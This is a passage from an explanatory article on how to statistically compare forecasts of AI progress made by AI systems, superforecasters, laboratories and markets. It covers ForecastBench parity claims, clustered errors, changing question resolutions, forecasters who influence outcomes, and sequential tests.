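w = 1/2 + (L_A − L_B)/(2G)

If the losses are equal, w is one half, so the best mixture is the plain average. Its Brier score is lower than either source's by G/4. So if two sources are equally accurate, neither encompasses the other unless their forecasts are identical. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, G is 0.04, and averaging them lowers the Brier score by 0.01.

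A less accurate forecaster can also improve a combined forecast, as long as its loss is higher by less than G. If G is 0.04, a source whose Brier score is worse by 0.01 should still get a weight of 0.375. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

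The formula distinguishes two situations that a test of equal accuracy does not. If a laboratory and a platform have similar scores because they share information, G is near zero and combining their forecasts gains almost nothing. This would be true of the experts and superforecasters whose medians for METR's time horizon differed by six minutes. If the laboratory and the platform have similar scores but often disagree, each has information the other lacks, and a planner should average their forecasts instead of choosing one.

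To test this formally, the analyst regresses A's errors (the outcome minus A's forecast) on the difference between the forecasts (B's minus A's). The slope estimates w, and a slope significantly above zero is evidence that B adds information. The estimate can be very noisy. In the unreviewed preprint *Beyond Brier*, ranking forecasters by this coefficient on two random halves of the questions had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for ranking them by Brier score. With a few dozen AI questions, a plain average of the two forecasts is probably safer than a weight fitted to past results.

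### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* prompted the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, to say how its own results compared. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

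None of these p-values is small enough to reject equal accuracy. The wider the range of differences in accuracy that the data also fail to reject, the less they support equal accuracy.

Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from the 57 resolved market questions in their 2024 round. In Dominus's comparison, the superforecasters beat market prices by 0.0173, slightly less than Cassi's 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent and the intervals can be combined. This gives Cassi a lead of about 0.005 over the superforecasters, with a 95% interval from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor.

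That range is wide enough that, on market questions, the data can't rule out a gap in either direction about as large as the overall gap between superforecasters and the general public in 2024. Nor do the data show equivalence within 0.02. Cassi's system was also the best of hundreds of entries, so its score probably includes some luck.

The evidence is stronger on questions drawn from data series, where the superforecasters have 521 resolved forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI systems matched them on these questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The institute thinks such questions may favor AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

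The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment linking them to newer systems becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and judged the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Its title says "likely", which fairly describes a judgment based on several kinds of evidence but is stronger than the p-values alone would support.

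Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". This is its strongest objection, but the baseline's age could bias the comparison in either direction. If superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, the baseline understates their current accuracy. But it overstates how well they would do now if market prices have become more accurate, because beating those prices by 0.0173 would be harder today than it was in 2024.

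Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The complaint is only partly right, because the superforecasters did see and discuss one another's forecasts halfway through. The AI systems also made just one forecast on each market question. ForecastBench may well underestimate what superforecasters can do for a client, but the conditions for the two sides were not very different in this respect.

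The benchmark favors the superforecasters because, as a reader of Bastani and colleagues commented, it compares a single AI model with the median of a crowd, so only the superforecasters benefit from averaging. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Copying may explain much of the performance of weaker systems, but it is unlikely to explain Cassi's result, because a system that only repeated the market price could match the market but not beat it. Good Judgment's stronger objection is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, don't require the kind of judgment its clients pay for.

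Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported in spring 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the institute's index. By August, according to Dominus, the leading AI system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions used to scale the index became harder. But the AI systems did improve. The leading one went from half a point below what copying the latest market price would have scored in April to more than four points above it in August.

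People tend to word such results more strongly as they repeat them. Alur and colleagues describe their system in one place as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and in another as having "performance equal to human superforecasters". In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench as one of two examples. De Neufville was more careful, and warned against concluding from recent tournaments that AI programs necessarily equal human forecasters.

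*AI forecasting in 2026* likewise doesn't accept the published results as conclusive. In one study it discusses, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions and a human crowd had 0.0952. The model did better than the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, which improved its score from 0.0999. They didn't recalibrate the crowd's.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by the start of December. A new round will replace the old baseline but may still lack statistical power. If both sides answer the same questions and their loss differences vary as much as those between superforecasters and the market did, a test on 57 resolved market questions would reliably detect only gaps in mean loss of about 0.024 or more. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take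 about 330 questions.

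## What the tests assume, and where AI forecasts break the assumptions

The estimate of 330 questions holds only if each question supplies independent evidence and both sides answer the same questions with similar information, under rules that don't change afterward. AI forecasts often break these conditions. This can make a difference in accuracy look more certain than it is, hide a real difference, or favor one kind of source.

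### One model release can settle many questions

A single model can set records in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week. Epoch AI notes that scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated across models, perhaps because the benchmarks all reflect one underlying level of capability.

If the loss differences on n questions all have correlation r with one another, the questions carry as much information as

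n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand questions are worth fewer than four.

The denominator is a version of the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*), the ratio of the true variance to the variance that the usual formula gives. Here the true standard error is √6.7 = 2.6 times what it would be for independent questions. The paired t-test understates the standard error by even more than this, because differences that move together also look less spread out than they are. If the differences are normally distributed, the test finds a significant difference between two equally accurate forecasters about half the time instead of one time in twenty.

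Correcting for positive correlation widens the interval, so it will rarely make an insignificant result significant. It also makes an insignificant result weaker evidence that the two sources are equally accurate.

The correlation that matters is between loss differences, not between outcomes. If A gives an event probability a, B gives it b, and the outcome is o, the difference in their Brier scores is

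(a − b)(a + b − 2o)

The loss differences on two questions have the same correlation as the outcomes if the same source gives the higher probability on both, and the opposite correlation if each source is higher on one. Correlated outcomes therefore distort the test most when one source expects faster progress than the other on every question, as the experts did on the four AI questions in 2022. If each source expects faster progress on some of the questions, the effects of a general surprise largely cancel out.

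The usual remedy is to sort the questions into clusters, such as all those that one model release settled, and to allow any correlation within a cluster but none between clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models that also works for two forecasters. It can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

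where a deviation is a question's loss difference minus the average loss difference. Suppose one release settled questions 1, 3, 6 and 9 of the ten invented questions. Their deviations are 0.07, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09, which add up to 0.45, and the square of that is 0.2025. The other six questions are clusters of one, and their squares add up to 0.0595. The standard error is √0.262/10 = 0.051. Treating every question as separate gives 0.034.

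The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test, where several questions concerned the same passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. When the standard error triples, the questions provide only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with all the paraphrases of a question. A block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive months, which keeps forecasts affected by the same news together. The blocks should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, so two years of six-month forecasts contain at most four separate blocks.

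Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can reject far too often when clusters are few or when some are much larger than others. AI benchmarks are likely to have both problems because a handful of major releases settle most of the questions. A bootstrap from three clusters has only ten distinct samples, and one draw in nine consists of the same cluster three times. A permutation test that flips the signs of whole clusters is an alternative, but five clusters, like five questions, are too few for a significant result.

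Questions can also be related in two ways at once. The 2025 and 2026 questions about FrontierMath share a benchmark, while the 2026 questions about FrontierMath and OSWorld may share a model release. To account for both, an analyst adds the variance from clustering by benchmark to the variance from clustering by release, then subtracts the variance from clustering by the combination, which would otherwise be counted twice. Economists have a similar problem when they compare forecasts for many countries in the same years. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops tests that allow for dependence between countries and uses them to compare OECD and IMF growth forecasts. A test of AI forecasts could use benchmarks in place of countries.

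### A lead can depend on the pace of progress

A source that extends the recent trend will do well while progress is steady, but one that expects acceleration will do better when progress speeds up. The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the expected loss difference stays the same over time, so it can miss this change. If B leads by 0.04 in three steady years and trails by 0.04 in three fast ones, the average difference is zero, even though the two sources weren't equally accurate in any year. It is also a mistake to collect results only from steady years and expect B's lead to last.

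Changes of this kind are common in economic forecasting. *What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) compared models of the carbon price with simpler benchmarks. The models' year-ahead forecasts significantly outperformed the benchmarks in late 2020 and part of 2021, but their relative performance tended to worsen by the end of 2022.

The study used the fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010. *Neural Forecasting of the Italian Sovereign Bond Market with Economic News* (2022) explains that the analyst calculates the Diebold-Mariano statistic repeatedly over a moving window. The cut-off is stricter than usual because every window adds another chance of a false positive. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes the related one-time reversal test, which is used to find a single date when the relative accuracy of two forecasters changed.

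These tests need long records. The carbon study used a window of 19 monthly forecasts. Collecting 19 annual AI forecasts would take 19 years. Asking more questions each year adds little information, because questions that resolve in the same year all depend on the same pace of progress.

Even if B won in all three steady years and lost in all three fast ones, the reversal would not be significant at the 5% level in a permutation test on the yearly averages. There are 20 ways to divide six years into two groups of three, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.10. With four years of each kind, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.03. The AI Digest survey has one year of results so far, so an answer is years away.

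Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, found that tests on a whole sample perform badly when relative accuracy changes only briefly, and that their power vanishes when the shock is very large. In a paired t-test, for example, a single very large loss difference increases both the size of the average and the standard error. As that difference grows without limit, the t statistic approaches 1 or −1 whatever happened on the other questions, so one enormous miss can prevent the test from finding any difference.

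Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such periods out of the main comparison. They illustrate the problem with professional forecasts of US economic output around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. This advice is harder to follow for AI, because sudden jumps are often what planners most want to anticipate. Leaving out the month of Minerva's jump on MATH would favor sources that are accurate only when little happens. It seems better to report results for quiet periods and jumps separately, using a definition of a jump that the analyst fixed before seeing any scores.

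### Later forecasters know more

Some comparisons mix forecasts from different dates, which favors whoever answered later. For example, Hypermind's forecasters had a month more of news than Metaculus and Steinhardt. Hypermind did worse on MMLU despite this advantage, so the comparison may understate the gap there. Its better result on MATH is more doubtful, because the extra weeks may have helped.

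The AI Digest survey had a larger problem of the same kind, because OpenAI announced o3 partway through. According to AI Digest (2025), o3's FrontierMath score of about 24% already exceeded the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. (The early median was therefore probably about 30 percentage points too low, rather than 30% too low in relative terms.)

Suppose everyone who answered before the announcement missed by 30 points and everyone who answered afterward missed by 10. If 70% of one group answered early and only 30% of another did, their average misses would be 24 and 16 points. The second group would look much more accurate, even though its members were no more skilled. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the groups' early and late respondents separately.

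People who forecast on the same day don't necessarily have the same information. The survey's organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured a Cybench score of 45% for OpenAI's o1, so they told respondents that the record was 35%. Anyone who had read that evaluation started from a figure ten points closer to the eventual result.

In the first round of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on the MATH record exceeding 55% in 2024, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time their forecasts were due. They seem to have missed that result. The experts' first-round forecasts were higher, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

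Whether to correct for unequal information depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out who reasons better, organisers should give everyone the same briefing. A planner who only wants to know whose forecast to use should compare forecasts that were available on the same date, without correcting for inside knowledge, because a laboratory that has seen its next model may forecast more accurately for that reason.

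### Missing answers are rarely missing at random

People usually choose which questions to answer. All the questions in the AI Digest survey were optional. Of its 421 respondents, 380 forecast RE-Bench but only 317 forecast revenue. If people skip questions they know little about, the published scores overstate how well the whole group would have done.

Inside knowledge can also keep people from forecasting, as it did with the tournament participant who knew GPT-4's MMLU result in advance. His forecast would probably have been among the best, so leaving it out made his group look slightly less informed than it was. If insiders regularly decline to forecast, comparisons measure how accurate experts are without inside knowledge. That may still be the right comparison for a government seeking advice, since insiders who won't forecast in a tournament may not share their secrets with officials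 either.

Comparing two sources only on the questions both answered removes differences in difficulty, but those questions may not represent the rest. To check this, we can calculate how different the missing answers would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose A and B both answered 80 of 100 questions, and B's average loss on those was 0.02 lower. B's total lead is 1.6, so A would have to beat B by an average of 0.08 on the other 20 to draw level. If B skipped those 20 because they were outside its field, a gap of that size might be plausible.

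Resolved questions can differ from open ones because a yes can come early but a no has to wait for the deadline, as with Metaculus's question about the Moon. Suppose 100 questions about what AI will do by 2030 each have a 50% chance of resolving yes. One forecaster says 50% on all of them, and another says 80%. By 2027, 20 questions have resolved yes and the other 80 are still open, so the forecaster who said 80% scores better on the resolved questions. In 2030, the full set has resolved 50 yes and 50 no, and the forecaster who said 50% scores better.

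| Brier score | Says 50% | Says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions resolved by 2027 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| All 100 questions in 2030 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The second forecaster looks far better in 2027 but scores worse in 2030. An early comparison therefore favors whoever expects faster progress. Analysts can prevent this by waiting until each question's original deadline to score it, even if it resolves early. They can get results sooner by asking for a probability for each year. They can then score the 2027 forecasts on all 100 questions at the end of that year, whether or not the events have happened.

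### The ruling can change after the forecast

Tests of forecast accuracy treat the outcome as a fact, but an AI benchmark score often depends on who measured it, when, and with which version of the benchmark.

For example, a December score on OSWorld may not measure the same thing as the starting score of 24.5%. Epoch AI reports that a July update changed most of the benchmark's tasks, that its maintainers have since revised 10% of the instructions, and that another 10% of the tasks depend on live web data. Epoch AI also revised the final result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

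On FrontierMath, the starting and final scores came from different evaluators. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was only 18.7%, so respondents who added their expected progress to OpenAI's figure started about six points too high by Epoch AI's measure. This may partly explain why forecasts made after the o3 announcement were too high.

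RE-Bench has seven tasks, but the final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them, and the evaluators hadn't tested the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The true record could have been higher. If it was, the median forecast of 1.1, which looks excellent against 1.13, was too low.

OpenAI's risk ratings show how much a single ruling can matter. The framework of April 2025 that dropped persuasion also redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the organisers expected both questions to be unresolvable. Epoch AI later counted the second as a yes. The median forecasts for the remaining questions give these scores:

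| Ruling on the weapons question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Unresolvable, so two questions remain | 0.14 |
| Yes | 0.26 |
| No | 0.12 |

The same forecasts score well under two of the rulings and slightly worse than a coin toss under the other. How a laboratory chose to organise its safety framework also determined which questions anyone could score.

Some disputes are about whether the rules allow a result. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, well above the record of 69.6% from a few weeks earlier. Forecasters disagreed about whether the result counted, because a comment under one Metaculus question banned calculators, and the ban may not have applied to another question. AI Digest refused to count o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, but Epoch AI listed it as the record after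 the o3 announcement.

Random errors in deciding how a forecast question resolved add noise, which makes a real difference in accuracy harder to detect. An error can also be systematic and favor one source over another, as when a benchmark's published result is too high and this helps the source that predicted faster progress.

Question writers can prevent many disputes by specifying the benchmark version, the evaluator, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and what happens if the benchmark disappears. Judges should rule without seeing the forecasts. If a ruling is still doubtful, the analyst can score the forecasts under every reasonable reading of the question and report whether the ranking changes.

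### Some forecasters can change the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score and can't affect the outcome. A laboratory that forecasts its own products may meet neither condition.

A laboratory that forecasts it will have a new system by September can move staff onto the project and raise its chance of success from 60% to 95%. If it then reports the new probability, its expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.05, even though it has not become better at predicting. OpenAI's date for an automated research intern was a goal as well as a forecast, so meeting it would be evidence of good management as much as of foresight.

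A warning can make the event it forecasts less likely. Suppose a government body gives a 40% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a hospital network within a year. Hospitals improve their defences and no attack succeeds. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 a forecast of 5% would get. But the warning may have been accurate when the government issued it, and it may have scored badly because it led hospitals to prevent an attack. A government can partly avoid this problem by also forecasting what would happen if nobody took new precautions, but that forecast can't be scored once people have taken them.

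Some statistical methods remain valid when forecasts influence events. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) allows the chance of an outcome to depend on the forecasts themselves. A test can then show which forecasts were closer to what happened, but not whether a laboratory did better because it foresaw events or because it controlled them. Choe and Ramdas also set aside the question of how to get forecasters to be honest.

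The scoring penalty for a dishonest forecast can be small. A laboratory that believes an event is 60% likely but announces 90% raises its expected Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09. It may accept that penalty if a forecast of rapid progress helps it to raise money or recruit researchers, particularly if nobody is scoring its forecasts. A laboratory might also understate progress towards dangerous abilities. Some survey respondents expected this on Cybench, though Epoch AI thinks they overestimated laboratories' reluctance to report such progress.

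Public bodies and institutes have incentives too. Officials may expect more blame for a false alarm than for a vague statement, or more for missing a disaster than for predicting one that never comes. An institute known for predicting rapid progress, or for doubting it, may find it awkward to publish an opposing forecast. It is unclear how much these incentives distort published AI forecasts.

Exaggeration makes a laboratory's forecasts less accurate and control over the outcome makes them more accurate, so a laboratory could get the same score as a forecasting platform because two large effects cancel out. The best way to separate these effects is to ask laboratories to forecast things they don't control, such as a rival's benchmark scores or the price of computing power. Organisers could also collect anonymous probabilities from laboratory staff and pay them for accuracy. If these private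 forecasts were much less optimistic than the company's announcement, that would suggest the announcement was partly marketing.

### Checking the results repeatedly

Standard tests require the analyst to decide in advance how many questions to use. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the classical methods are valid only for an evaluation period fixed beforehand. But a leaderboard changes whenever questions resolve, and people check it repeatedly. If they announce a winner the first time p falls below 0.05, each additional check raises the chance of a false positive.

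Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated repeated testing with 600 forecasts. An analyst who tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts as well as at the end, and stopped at the first significant result, found a false difference 12% of the time instead of 5%. The rate reached 15% in other versions of the simulation. The same problem arises less visibly when researchers test a method on a few questions and continue only if it looks promising.

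Henzi and Ziegel's solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. An analyst starts with $1 and bets against the claim that A is at least as accurate as B. She chooses bets that can't make money on average if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often she looks, so she can reject the claim as soon as she reaches $20.

With Brier scores, the bet depends on the midpoint between the two forecasts. Suppose A says 60% and B says 80%. A's expected loss is lower than B's if the true probability is below 70%, and higher if it is above. The analyst chooses a probability above 70%, such as 75%, and multiplies her money by

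- 0.75/0.70 = 1.07 if the event happens
- 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 if it doesn't

If the true probability is 70%, her money stays the same on average, because 0.7 × 1.071 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 1. If B is right and the true probability is 80%, her money tends to grow, typically reaching $20 after about 160 such questions. A one-sided test with a fixed sample of 99 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Being able to stop at any time therefore reduces the test's power, as Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge. But when they compared rain forecasts at four European airports, their method and the standard tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

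The claim in their test is that A is at least as good as B at every point in time. A few occasions when B was better can be enough to reject that claim, so rejecting it doesn't prove that B is better overall. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every seventh day and much worse on the other six. A powerful test would reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, although the rival is clearly better overall.

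Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average difference so far. They calculate a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each question. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average difference up to that point. An analyst can check after each question and declare a winner when the interval excludes zero. The method also doesn't require a stable difference, because the average it estimates can change over time.

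The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. If the spread of the loss differences is known and the analyst tunes the sequence for a particular number of questions, the interval at that number is about 1.55 times as wide as usual, so matching the usual precision takes about 2.4 times as many questions. Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games and found that Las Vegas betting odds were more accurate than forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The difference became clear after about 10,000 games, and a comparison of AI forecasts is likely to have far fewer questions than that.

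Long delays between forecasts and outcomes add to the problem. If an analyst wants to stop today but has bets on questions that won't resolve for a year, she can't yet know how much money she has. Henzi and Ziegel's solution is to wait until she would have enough even if those bets went as badly as possible. In their simulations, this method lost more power relative to the Diebold-Mariano test when forecasts were made further ahead.

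Multiplying the results also requires the questions to resolve one after another, but a model release can resolve ten at once. The analyst can average the results of the bets within each release, which is valid however strongly they are correlated, and then multiply the averages across releases. This works only if the forecasters answer each new batch after the previous one has resolved. With forecasts of 60% and 80% and the bets above, reaching $20 would take 44 releases even if every event happened. It would still take nine with the boldest possible bets, which lose everything if the event doesn't happen.
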